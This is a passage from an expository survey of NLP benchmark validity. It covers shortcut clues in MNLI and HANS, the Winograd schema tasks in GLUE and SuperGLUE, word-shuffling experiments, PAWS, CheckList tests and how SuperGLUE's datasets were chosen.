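Large language models are much better at this. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) gave GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, instructions but no training examples. It scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS. The main results don't break down the HANS score by label, so GPT-4o could have scored 100% where the rules work and only 64% where they fail. Even 64% would be four times BERT's original 16% on overlap. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) reports only 50% to 57% on HANS for several openly available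 models, but they had learned the task from just 32 SNLI examples, and some were barely above chance on SNLI itself. No HANS results seem to exist for the strongest models of 2026, which are far more capable than GPT-4o, so BERT's failure in 2019 is weak evidence of how they would perform.

MNLI's clues, on the other hand, still affect scores. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted all the nouns from MNLI and from ANLI, a dataset whose annotators had tried to write hypotheses that fool strong models. They then calculated how much of its lead over guessing each model kept:

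R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (original accuracy − chance).

GPT-4o had scored 48 points above guessing on MNLI. Corrected for its tendency to repeat one answer, its loss was about 21 of those points, so R, the share it kept, was 56%. On ANLI, R was 26%. All the models that answered directly, from the small RoBERTa to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, kept between 36% and 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, though it was tested on only 400 items per dataset.

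The models might have memorised MNLI, which has been online for years. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new pairs with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, and had volunteers check the labels. Some hypotheses followed MNLI's instructions to its crowdworkers, while others followed instructions that excluded the best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions. When the experimenters deleted nouns, all eight large language models kept more of their lead on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others. This difference reversed when the experimenters instead deleted function words, which carry many of the clues.

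This is good evidence that hypotheses written to MNLI's instructions contain clues to the answer. It is weaker evidence about how the models process intact sentences, because a model may rely on a remaining "not" when the nouns are missing and still use the full pair properly to classify it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that such results are more informative about the benchmark than about the model.

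## Winograd schemas inside GLUE: a targeted test turned into one more dataset

WNLI, GLUE's smallest dataset, comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test whose inventors tried hard to keep out the kind of clues that MNLI's crowdworkers accidentally put into their sentences. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the challenge in 2010 and named it after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" refers to the councilmen, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it refer to the demonstrators. Readers see this at once, apparently because they know why a council might refuse a permit.

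### Why the sentences come in pairs

The pair works as a control. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains that any clue unconnected with the changed word favours the same answer in both sentences, so it must be wrong in one of them. A program that always chooses the candidate nearest the pronoun would pick the demonstrators both times. Levesque and his collaborators planned to draw one sentence from each pair at random, so this program's expected score would be 50%, the same as guessing. People score about 92% in several studies.

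Writing schemas in pairs does not stop the changed word itself from hinting at the answer. For example, a schema might say that a racecar zoomed by a school bus because "it" was going so fast, or so slow. "Racecar" and "fast" often occur together in text, so a program could answer by association. The rules exclude such schemas, but the writer has to notice the problem. Annotators later judged that association was enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences in WSC273, the standard collection. Good schemas are also slow to write, and Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, produced about three an hour.

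The Winograd Schema Challenge ran as a competition only once, in 2016. The best of six systems scored 58% on 60 preliminary questions about pronouns in published text.

### Four items from one schema

To fit GLUE's format, its builders turned the pronoun question into an inference task. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and asked whether the original sentence entailed the result. Winograd's pair would produce four items:

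| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| … because they feared violence | The city councilmen feared violence | Entailment |
| … because they feared violence | The demonstrators feared violence | Not entailment |
| … because they advocated violence | The city councilmen advocated violence | Not entailment |
| … because they advocated violence | The demonstrators advocated violence | Entailment |

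GLUE scores each item separately, so a system no longer has to choose between the candidates. It can accept both hypotheses about "feared", although only one can be right. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a WNLI score therefore has no systematic relation to a score on the original task.

The WNLI test data also lacks part of the original control against shortcuts. Levesque's plan scored single sentences too, but every sentence had a twin, and the test used one of the two at random. Kocijan and Davis's survey notes that some WNLI items have no twin, so a shortcut is not guaranteed to fail half the time.

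A program that always answers "not entailment" scores 65.1% on WNLI's test set, so the score to beat is no longer 50%. Only about 51 of the 146 items are entailments. If every sentence had two candidates for the pronoun, half the items would be entailments, so some sentences probably have more than two.

### Constant answers

For more than a year, no system trained on the task did better than that. The training set has only 634 items, which a large model can easily memorise. Memorising them hurts its performance on the development data, where many of the training premises reappear with a different hypothesis and the opposite label. For example, a model might learn from the first row of the table that the "feared" sentence goes with "entailment", then get the second row wrong when it appears in the development data.

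Developers use the development data to decide when to stop training and which version of a model to keep, but here it misled them. *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?* (2018) reports that few of its models reached 56.3%, the score for always giving the more common development label. When a model scored lower, the experimenters replaced its predictions with that constant answer. BERT's leaderboard entry also gave the majority answer throughout because, according to *BERT* (2018), every trained system submitted until then had scored below the 65.1% that this answer earns.

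The rules allowed this, and it made sense for anyone who wanted a high average, but it added 7.2 points to a system's GLUE score for answers that did not depend on the sentences.

Nangia and Bowman note that several papers excused their poor results on WNLI by calling the task broken. They reply that crowdworkers scored 95.9% on it, one of the highest human scores in GLUE. Both sides were partly right, because the sentences were sound but the split between training and development data was flawed. In 2025, *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* still left WNLI out because of that split.

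### Choosing between candidates again

The first system to beat the constant answer turned GLUE's sentence pairs back into pronoun problems. Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019), in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, matched each hypothesis to the part of the premise it came from to find the pronoun that GLUE had replaced. They hid that pronoun in the premise and had BERT estimate how probable each noun in the sentence was in its place. If the hypothesis contained the most probable noun, the system answered "entailment".

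They also trained BERT on two more datasets. The first was a set of 1,886 pronoun problems that Rahman and Ng had published in 2012, with looser rules than Levesque's. They generated the second, MaskedWiki, from Wikipedia with a program that looked for sentences containing the same noun twice and hid the second occurrence. In "The museum sold the painting because the museum needed money", it would hide the second "museum" and offer "painting" as the wrong answer. The program found about 130 million examples, of which they kept 2.4 million. In a sample of 200, they judged 45% hard, 45.5% easy and 8.5% impossible to answer. The rest were processing errors.

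During this training, BERT adjusted itself to reduce the quantity

L = −log P(c₁|s) + α × max(0, log P(c₂|s) − log P(c₁|s) + β),

where s is the sentence with the gap, c₁ the correct noun and c₂ a wrong one. The first term falls as the correct noun becomes more probable. The second is a penalty that disappears only when the correct noun is sufficiently more probable than the wrong one. With their setting of β = 0.2, it has to be about 1.22 times as probable. With α = 20, two equally probable nouns incur a penalty of 4.

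| Extra training for BERT | WSC273 | WNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 65.8% |
| MaskedWiki | 61.9% | 71.2% |
| Rahman and Ng's problems | 71.4% | 71.9% |
| Both | 72.5% | 74.7% |

With only the choice between candidates restored, BERT scored 65.8%, just one item better than giving the same answer every time. It also needed training on pronouns, and most of the benefit came from the small handwritten collection. Adding the 2.4 million Wikipedia examples improved the results by only four items on WNLI and three on WSC273, which could be due to chance.

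Pairs seem to help in training as well as testing. With only half of Rahman and Ng's training problems, BERT scored 70.3% on WSC273 if the half consisted of complete pairs and 66.3% if it had one sentence from each pair.

Scores then rose quickly. The ranking of 25 July 2019 reproduced in *RoBERTa* lists XLNet's entry at 90.4% on WNLI, and RoBERTa's and MT-DNN's at 89.0%. In the SuperGLUE paper, Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to 90.4% to "data augmentation", meaning extra training examples of this kind. That is probably only part of the explanation. RoBERTa's developers adopted the 2019 method's training formula but used no additional pronoun data, and they could train on less than half of the items provided, because the formula needs items in which the candidate is correct. *XLNet* (2019) reports using the formula for WNLI too. Evidently, a better-pretrained model trained to compare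 candidates needed much less pronoun training data than BERT.

### The value of 37 answers

XLNet's 90.4% is 132 correct items out of 146, or 37 more than the constant answer gets. Because GLUE gives each of its nine tasks equal weight, those 37 items were worth

(90.4 − 65.1) / 9 = 2.8 points

of GLUE score. XLNet's lead over the human baseline in July 2019 was 88.4 − 87.1 = 1.3 points. With the constant answer on WNLI and everything else unchanged, it would have scored about 85.6 and stayed below the baseline. Even 18 more wrong answers on WNLI would have been enough to lose the lead.

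MT-DNN's gain was just as uneven. Its average score rose from 83.9 in May 2019, when it scored 65.1% on WNLI, to 87.6 in July, and WNLI accounted for 2.7 of those 3.7 points. Improvement on one small set of pronoun questions therefore made up most of what looked, from the average, like a large advance in general language understanding.

XLNet's lead over the crowdworkers did not depend on WNLI. Without that task, XLNet averages about 88 and the crowdworkers about 86, and MT-DNN's May entry was already level with the workers on the remaining eight tasks. The human score also includes WNLI, and people did very well on it. WNLI had held down the systems' averages, so the timing of the headline depended on solving it.

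GLUE used 146 items to help rank systems a tenth of a point apart, a finer comparison than the test's inventors ever intended. Kocijan and Davis's survey defends small collections by arguing that 100 items are enough to distinguish a system that scores 50% from people, who score 95%.

### SuperGLUE's version and WinoGrande

SuperGLUE kept the task, under the name WSC, and fixed some of the problems with GLUE's version. A system receives a text with one pronoun and one noun marked, and decides whether the pronoun refers to the noun. In one example, Mark has told Pete many lies, which Pete has put in a book, and the next sentence is "He should have been more truthful." The marked words are "He" and "Pete", and the answer is no because "He" refers to Mark. Wang and colleagues also made sure that no sentence appears in more than one of the training, development and test sets.

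SuperGLUE still scores each candidate alone, and giving the same answer every time gets 65.1%. Its BERT baseline scored 64.3%, one fewer correct item, while people scored 100%. RoBERTa's developers used this version of the data for their GLUE entry because the marked words made the candidates easier to compare.

In 2019 researchers led by Keisuke Sakaguchi tried to make the test larger and harder. Crowdworkers wrote about 44,000 sentences for their dataset, WinoGrande, under rules close to Levesque's. The researchers trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, using a fine-tuned RoBERTa's numerical representation of each sentence. They repeatedly discarded sentences that more than 75% of the classifiers got right, until 12,282 remained.

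This filter should remove many clues, but it often discarded one sentence of a pair and kept the other. According to the survey, 56% of the remaining sentences have no twin, so the filter weakened the control that had made Winograd's pair informative.

Some items also still contain clues to the answer. In one, Justin has been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the question is who had terrible nerves. A program can answer by associating "nerves" with "anxiety". In another, the text describes the tables as round and the tablecloths as square, and the question is which were square.

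### Scoring both sentences together

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, proposed giving a point only when a model gets both sentences of a pair right. Independent guessing then scores 25%, and a rule that ignores the changed word scores nothing. They tested RoBERTa after fine-tuning it on WinoGrande:

| Test | Single sentences | Whole pairs |
|---|---|---|
| WSC273 | 89.7% | 79.4% |
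| WinoGrande, development data | 71.5% | 58.5% |

They left out sentences without a twin. On the full WinoGrande development set the model scored 78.3%, which implies about 84% on the sentences without twins. Those sentences were evidently much easier, perhaps because they contain more clues.

A lower score on pairs than on single sentences does not by itself show that a model uses a shortcut. RoBERTa got both sentences right in 108 of the 136 pairs from WSC273 (79%) and exactly one right in the other 28. If it had made mistakes at the same overall rate but at random, it would have solved about 80% of the pairs. A person who gets 92% of the sentences right would solve between 84% and 92% of the pairs. The pair score is still more informative than the sentence score, because it measures how often a model responds correctly to the changed word.

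Elazar and colleagues found better evidence of shortcuts by deleting both candidates from each sentence. This left fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and RoBERTa had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase as before. Nobody could work out the answer from the fragment, but the model solved 40.4% of the WSC273 pairs, well above chance, and 31.1% on WinoGrande. Some of the WSC273 result may come from memory, since the trophy example is famous and RoBERTa's pretraining text included many web pages. Clues or memory therefore explain part of the 79.4%, though probably not most of it.

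They also tested models without fine-tuning. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun, hid the word that differs between the paired sentences, and compared the probabilities of the two possible words. "Large" should be more probable in "the trophy is too ___", and "small" in "the brown suitcase is too ___". The largest ALBERT solved 57.6% of the WSC273 pairs but 20.8% of those from WinoGrande, and RoBERTa solved 47.8% and 12.5%, respectively.

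Elazar and colleagues treat WinoGrande as the better test, but they go too far in concluding that the models perform randomly. RoBERTa's figures imply that it got exactly one sentence right in about 85% of the WinoGrande pairs, so it usually preferred the same word whichever noun came before. That is a more specific failure than guessing. WinoGrande's filter had also removed sentences that were easy for classifiers built on RoBERTa. On WSC273, ALBERT still solved 54.8% of the pairs after the experimenters removed the sentences that annotators had found solvable by association. Memory could account for some of that, but pretraining had probably also taught the model something useful about pronouns.

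### Pronoun resolution and common sense

There is good evidence that the gains of 2019 included real skill. After BERT was fine-tuned on Rahman and Ng's sentences, it improved on different sentences, including WNLI's private test set. Learning the question format can't explain the rise from 65% to 90%, because BERT still scored only 65.8% when it used the new format without the fine-tuning.

In about half of the WSC273 sentences, however, the two candidates can be swapped, which should reverse the answer. The best BERT model in the 2019 experiments was right on 73.2% of these sentences in their original form and 71.0% after the swap, but it changed its answer correctly only 55% of the time. Fine-tuning also taught models facts. One WinoGrande training sentence compares a steel property with a wooden one and calls one harder, which could help a model with a WSC273 sentence about a steel ball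 crashing through a table. Elazar and colleagues doubt that the training sentence would teach the model anything about styrofoam, and argue that no training set could cover common sense one fact at a time.

So the higher scores mainly reflected better pronoun resolution, with some help from clues and from practice on similar questions. They were much weaker evidence of common sense, which Levesque had wanted to test. The 2022 survey, two of whose authors had developed the challenge with him, accepts this. Its authors had assumed that a machine would need common sense to resolve these pronouns because people seem to use it. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis that engineers would find clever tricks for this narrow kind of question. The survey's authors now agree, and doubt that any large collection of short questions of one type can adequately test common sense.

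This objection applies to the original schemas as much as to GLUE's version. A carefully controlled test can show that a system handles one phenomenon, but inferring a broad ability from that requires further argument.

The challenge as Levesque posed it is solved. GPT-3 scored 88.3% on WSC273 in 2020 without fine-tuning, although its training text contained some of the questions. By 2021 a fine-tuned version of T5 had reached 91.3% on WinoGrande, where people score 94%. These figures predate the far more capable models of 2026, and the test has little room left to distinguish between strong systems. Part of that room comes from badly written items, such as the one about the square tablecloths.

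## Question pairs and film reviews: scores that survive shuffled words and fail simple tests

The sentences in a Winograd pair differ by one word. Researchers have also tested models by reordering a sentence's words, and by writing new sentences that should be easy for anyone who can do the task. They have done both with two of GLUE's larger datasets, QQP (pairs of Quora questions) and SST-2 (sentences from film reviews). Fine-tuned versions of BERT and RoBERTa are more than 90% accurate on both datasets.

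### Shuffled sentences

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the smaller versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on seven GLUE tasks, then scrambled the word order in the development data. For the six tasks with two labels, they kept only examples that a model had classified correctly, half from each label, so accuracy started at 100% and guessing would score 50%. In tasks with two inputs, they shuffled the words of a sentence in one and left the other unchanged. "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" might become "marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung?" In a second test, they swapped only two nouns, which gave "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?"

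| Task | Answers unchanged after shuffling | Answers unchanged after swapping two nouns |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 50.7% | 71.8% |
| RTE | 75.7% | 85.9% |
| QQP | 83.2% | 86.9% |
| MRPC | 83.9% | 96.5% |
| SST-2 | 84.0% | 97.8% |
| QNLI | 89.4% | 94.3% |

CoLA is the exception because it tests whether a sentence is grammatical. The models correctly labeled almost every shuffled sentence ungrammatical, so shuffling changed their labels only for the half of the examples that were originally grammatical.

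The 83.2% for QQP needs careful interpretation because half of the question pairs had different meanings to begin with, and "different" is still a good answer after the words of one question are shuffled. But even if the models kept all of those answers, they must still have labeled about 66% of the true duplicates as duplicates after the shuffling.

To find out what the models relied on, Pham and colleagues looked at the SST-2 sentences that RoBERTa labelled correctly in all five shuffles, about 65% of the development set. They estimated which word mattered most in each sentence by hiding words at random and recording how the model's confidence changed. About 57% of these words appeared in a dictionary of positive and negative words. All the sentences whose most important word was positive were themselves positive, and 94% of those whose most important word was negative were negative. Pham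 and colleagues conclude that a single word predicts the label of at least 60% of SST-2's sentences. Only about 37% of the sentences have a most important word that was found in the dictionary, so the estimate seems to assume that the other words predict the label about as well.

In tasks with two inputs, models relied heavily on matching words across the inputs. RoBERTa has 144 attention heads, the components that relate words to each other, and Pham and colleagues identified 15 that linked similar words in the question and the answer on QNLI. Switching off these 15 lowered accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0%.

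The researchers also tried to make RoBERTa more sensitive to word order. Before the usual fine-tuning, they trained it to tell real sentences from copies with two words swapped. On shuffled QQP examples, the share of unchanged answers fell from 87.7% to 77.1%. Ordinary QQP accuracy barely changed, from 91.12% to an average of 91.19%, and SST-2 accuracy fell by 0.28 points.

### Pretraining on shuffled text

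These models had learned from normal English before their inputs were scrambled. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) scrambled the pretraining text instead. They trained RoBERTa from scratch on 16 GB of books and Wikipedia articles with the words shuffled within every sentence, then fine-tuned and tested it on ordinary GLUE data. For comparison, they pretrained another model on words drawn at random according to their frequency and fine-tuned a third without pretraining.

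| Pretraining text | QQP | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.3% | 93.8% | 86.1% |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | within 0.3 points of normal | 90.4% | 82.6% |
| Random words | 85.6% | 83.2% | 71.9% |
| None | 81.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% |

Across the tasks scored by accuracy, shuffling lowered scores by 3.3 points on average. The network in the bottom row, trained only on QQP's training questions, was right 81.5% of the time, so pretraining of any kind added less than ten points to the normal model's score.

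The loss may be small because GLUE's tasks don't need word order, or because the model learns what it needs about order during fine-tuning. To test this, Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning data as well. Accuracy on QQP fell only slightly, which suggests that QQP hardly needs word order. Accuracy on SST-2 could still exceed 80% but fell noticeably, so the models had probably learned something about order from the unshuffled film reviews.

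The shuffled text also kept some of its original order. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) points out that RoBERTa splits rarer words into pieces, and that Sinha's group had shuffled the words before this step. The pieces of each word therefore stayed in sequence, and in short sentences some neighbouring words stayed together by chance. A simple classifier using the shuffled model's internal representations could tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence 65% to 72% of the time. Its accuracy was about 81% with the normal model, and barely better than guessing with a model that had no position information.

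Ravishankar and colleagues then tried tasks outside GLUE. On six of them, including WinoGrande, the shuffled model scored 8.1 points lower than the normal one on average. The small loss on GLUE therefore partly reflects how little its tasks depend on word order.

### When the words give away the order

Pham and colleagues were too strict in expecting a system that understands language to reject a scrambled sentence or, failing that, to guess. Most readers can work out the original wording of the scrambled question about marijuana and lung cancer, and Pham and colleagues cite experiments in which people coped with scrambled sentences.

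In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) measured how often people can tell who did what to whom from the words alone. They took a verb, its subject and its object from real sentences, removed the grammatical endings, and asked people which noun did the action. Given "chewed", "bone" and "dog", for example, people can tell that the dog did the chewing without knowing the word order. English speakers chose correctly about 89% of the time and Russian speakers about 87%. Mahowald and colleagues conclude that grammar is necessary for telling who did what to whom in at most 10% to 15% of such sentences. They left out clauses with pronouns, and longer sentences contain other relations that may be harder to guess.

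GLUE's own sentences are similarly redundant. Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, shuffled the words of every input sentence and then had GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, search for their most probable order. They gave both versions to BERT models that had learned from normal text:

| Task | Original order | Random order | Order guessed by GPT-2 |
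|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, accuracy | 91.9 | 80.7 | 86.0 |
| MNLI, accuracy | 83.7 | 65.5 | 79.4 |
| QQP, one of its two metrics | 90.6 | 74.2 | 88.9 |

BERT uses word order, since randomly shuffling the words lowers its performance considerably. But most of the information in word order can be recovered from the words alone, so a model that gives a jumbled question the same label as the original may be behaving reasonably.

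Sinha and colleagues anticipated this defence. They argue that a model that guesses the word order finds the most likely order, while a sentence's meaning depends on the actual order. For example, "The onion chopped the chef" is unlikely, but any English speaker understands it. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, tested BERT and GPT-2 on sentences like this. They trained small classifiers to predict whether a noun was a subject or an object from the model's internal representation of it. In the early layers, the result depended mostly on the noun itself, so "chef" was classified as a subject wherever it stood. In the later layers, the classifiers were usually right about both the normal and the swapped sentence. When the researchers moved words by up to two places, the classifiers were close to chance on nouns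 in unusual roles.

So pretraining had taught these models to represent word order where it matters. But QQP contains very few pairs that could show whether a model fine-tuned on question pairs uses this ability.

### PAWS: the same words with another meaning

In about 1,000 of QQP's 400,000 question pairs, both questions use exactly the same words. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) found in *PAWS* that 80% of these pairs are paraphrases. In the other 200 or so, the order of the words changes the meaning. Those pairs make up 0.05% of the dataset, too few to affect a score noticeably.

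Zhang and colleagues made many more such pairs. Their program swapped words of the same type within a sentence, such as two adjectives or two place names, and used a language model to discard unnatural results. For example, it turned "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" People corrected or rejected the new sentences, and five annotators then judged whether the two sentences in each pair meant the same thing. The dataset keeps only pairs on which at least four agreed. Of the 12,665 pairs made from Quora questions, 31% are paraphrases.

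The table gives accuracy for a method that compares only single words and neighbouring word pairs, for a BiLSTM, and for BERT:

| Model | QQP | PAWS, after training on QQP | PAWS, after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| BiLSTM | 86.3% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

Always answering "same meaning" would score about 31% on PAWS, close to BERT's score, so BERT was doing little else. Given its training data, this was a reasonable strategy, because the answer is right for four out of five natural pairs with identical words. In PAWS, most such pairs differ in meaning, so a low score mostly shows that BERT had no other criterion for judging them.

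Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data fixed this failure, but BERT's accuracy on QQP stayed at exactly 90.5%. As with MNLI and HANS, the benchmark score did not reflect the improvement. BERT's 85.0% on PAWS after this training is well above the roughly 69% it would get by always answering "different", though some of that accuracy may come from new clues, such as the distance between the swapped words. Sinha and colleagues cite work by Yu and Ettinger that raises this possibility.

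Word order does matter in PAWS. On the version made from Wikipedia sentences, Sinha's model pretrained on normal sentences scored 94.5%, the one pretrained on shuffled sentences scored 89.7%, and one without position information scored 57.2%. Fine-tuning on suitable examples apparently taught the shuffled model most of what it had missed about word order in pretraining.

### CheckList: simple tests from templates

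PAWS tests one weakness on one task. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed a general procedure called CheckList, borrowed from software testing. The tester goes through a list of capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation, names and the order of events, and tries up to three types of test for each.

| Type of test | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Simple items with a known answer | "The food is not poor" should not count as negative |
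| Invariance | A change that should leave the answer alone | Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline |
| Directional expectation | A change that should move the answer in a known direction | Adding "You are lame" should not make a tweet more positive |

Invariance tests only compare a model's answers before and after a change to the text, so they need no labels and can use any collection of real text. For the first type of test, testers can use templates, as in HANS, to produce hundreds of items from one idea.

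Ribeiro and colleagues applied this method to the smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa. The table below shows failure rates on a selection of their tests next to the models' error rates on the benchmark.

| Test | Example | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SST-2 benchmark errors** | | 7.3% | 5.2% |
| Plainly positive or negative adjective | "That cabin crew is extraordinary" | 0.0% | 0.2% |
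| Negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Negation far from the adjective | "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great" | 74.0% | 30.2% |
| Question answered with "no" | "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 55.4% | 54.8% |
| **QQP benchmark errors** | | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| "Before" and "after" | Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm, or after 10pm? | 98.0% | 34.4% |
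| Active and passive, same meaning | "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" | 65.8% | 98.6% |
| Active and passive, different meaning | "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" | 97.4% | 100.0% |
| The two questions in reverse order | Any real pair | 4.4% | 2.2% |

The two models are 0.2 points apart on QQP, but they differ by more than 60 points on the test of "before" and "after". RoBERTa also fails nearly all of both tests of the passive. This is odd because the correct answer is "same" in one test and "different" in the other, so a model that always gave one answer would pass one of them.

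Some of the other tests are less fair. SST-2 has only two labels, but Ribeiro and colleagues also tested neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", and BERT failed 94.6% of them. They counted an answer as neutral if the model gave the positive label a probability between one third and two thirds, which it had not been trained to do. Most of the test sentences are also about airlines, while the research models were trained on film reviews. But commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, sold for uses that include analysing social media, did worse than the two research models on almost every test that did not involve neutral answers. On negation at the end of a sentence, all three services failed at least 90% of the time.

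The team behind Microsoft's service already had its own test sets for negation and other problems. In a session of about five hours, the team came up with about 30 tests, ran about 20, and found many faults it had not known about.

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a small controlled study in which 18 people with experience in language processing had two hours to find faults in BERT fine-tuned on QQP. Six worked without help, six received the list of capabilities, and six received both the list and the template tools.

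| Average per person | No help | List only | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Items per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Faults worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in faults found came from the list. The templates produced about forty times as many items per test, but with six people in each group, the rise from 5.5 to 6.2 faults could easily be chance. Participants rated the severity of the faults they found themselves, though a new user who rated them again reached nearly the same totals.

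### Rare constructions and old models

How much these failures matter depends on how often people write such sentences. About 18% of SST-2's development sentences contain some form of negation, and BERT was right on 91.5% of them, only slightly below its overall 92.7%. RoBERTa was right on 93.9%. Either the models could handle the negations that reviewers usually write, or the other words were enough to predict the label. Either way, a failure rate of 85% on one template is a very poor estimate of how often BERT would mislabel a film review.

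Ribeiro and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same figures, that accuracy on the original data can be misleading. Both readings are reasonable, but for different uses. A film studio that counts opinions across thousands of reviews can tolerate a model that misreads unusual negations. A question site that merged duplicates with a model that missed such distinctions would send someone who asks about eating before 10pm to the answer about eating after it. *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*, an overview of the field from around 2021, agrees with Ribeiro and colleagues. It argues that once average performance is high, researchers should look at unusual examples and worst cases, and recommends CheckList as one way to do so. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) accept that leading systems failed simple tests,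 but warn that experts tend to write items about phenomena they already study, so a long list of failures may be poor evidence of how common each one is.

The models' age also limits these findings. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, complains that researchers often cite the failures of old models as if they applied to current ones. In a random sample of ten papers analysing pretrained models at a 2021 conference, five covered only BERT, and none covered a model newer than summer 2019. The CheckList results partly support Bowman's complaint. RoBERTa came out less than a year after BERT and nearly eliminated the failures on negation at the end of a sentence, but it did no better on questions answered with "no".

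Experiments with newer models have tested other kinds of reordering. *The Order Effect* (2025) reports that large language models almost always lost accuracy when the experimenters rearranged parts of the input, such as the answer choices in a multiple-choice question. In CheckList's terms, the models failed an invariance test. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) describes an experiment closer to those on GLUE. The experimenters shuffled the words of written-out reasoning about problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and had models extract the final answers from the shuffled text. Accuracy was between 62% and 90%, compared with less than 3% when random words replaced the original ones. Reasoning text may well state its answer outright, so this is weak evidence about how the models read an ordinary sentence. But it does suggest that they can still get a lot of information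 from words without their order, as BERT did with Quora's questions.

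## SuperGLUE: harder datasets and the claim to beat humans

Tests such as PAWS and CheckList target particular weaknesses in models that score above 90% on GLUE's datasets. In 2019, as systems came close to GLUE's human baseline, its builders, Wang and colleagues, instead looked for datasets that stayed hard even for a model trained on them. They kept most of GLUE's design in the new benchmark, SuperGLUE, including the use of existing datasets, private test labels and an equally weighted average. They wanted "a simple, hard-to-game measure of progress" towards general language understanding in English.

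### From 30 proposals to eight datasets

An open call to language researchers brought in about 30 proposals. A dataset qualified if it tested understanding of English text, needed no specialist knowledge, and was beyond current systems but manageable for most college-educated speakers. It also had to come with public training data, a licence that allowed research use, a reliable automatic metric and a fairly simple format. Wang and colleagues insisted on existing data to avoid the risks of newly created datasets. As with GLUE, this meant they could only test abilities that existing datasets covered.

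Many datasets proposed for SuperGLUE were rejected because of their licensing or format. Most medical datasets, for instance, are available only with the owner's permission. QuAC, a set of questions asked in a running conversation, differed so much from the other tasks that competitors might have focused on designing models just for it.

For the remaining proposals, the builders compared a fine-tuned BERT with human performance. They dropped datasets that people found hard without long training, and those where BERT scored close to or above people. The table gives accuracy or F1 for some of the dropped datasets.

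| Dropped dataset | What the system decides | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS, Wikipedia version | Do two sentences with much the same words mean the same? | 91.9 | 84 |
| GAP | Whom does the pronoun refer to? | 91.0 | 94.9 |
| Query Well-Formedness | Is this search query a well-formed question? | 82.3 | 88.4 |
| Ultra-Fine Entity Typing | Does this category fit the phrase? | 55.0 | 60.2 |
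| Quora Insincere Questions | Is the question insincere? | 67.2 | 66.7 |

Two of GLUE's tasks stayed because they were its hardest: RTE and the Winograd task, in a revised form called WSC. With six new datasets, that made eight:

| Dataset | What the system decides | Training items | Test items | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Is the answer to a Google user's question yes or no, given a Wikipedia passage? | 9,427 | 3,245 | Accuracy |
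| CB | Does the speaker treat a clause as true, false or neither? | 250 | 250 | Accuracy and F1 |
| COPA | Which of two sentences is the likelier cause or effect? | 400 | 500 | Accuracy |
| MultiRC | Which of several answers to a question about a paragraph are right? | 5,100 | 1,800 | F1 and exact match |
| ReCoRD | Which name fills the gap in a sentence about a news article? | 101,000 | 10,000 | F1 and exact match |
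| RTE | Entailment or not? | 2,500 | 3,000 | Accuracy |
| WiC | Does a word have the same sense in two contexts? | 6,000 | 1,400 | Accuracy |
| WSC | Does the pronoun refer to the marked noun? | 554 | 146 | Accuracy |

The SuperGLUE paper lists only 300 test items for RTE, which is apparently a misprint, since the data are the same as in GLUE. On MultiRC, exact match counts a question as correct only if the system judges every candidate answer correctly.

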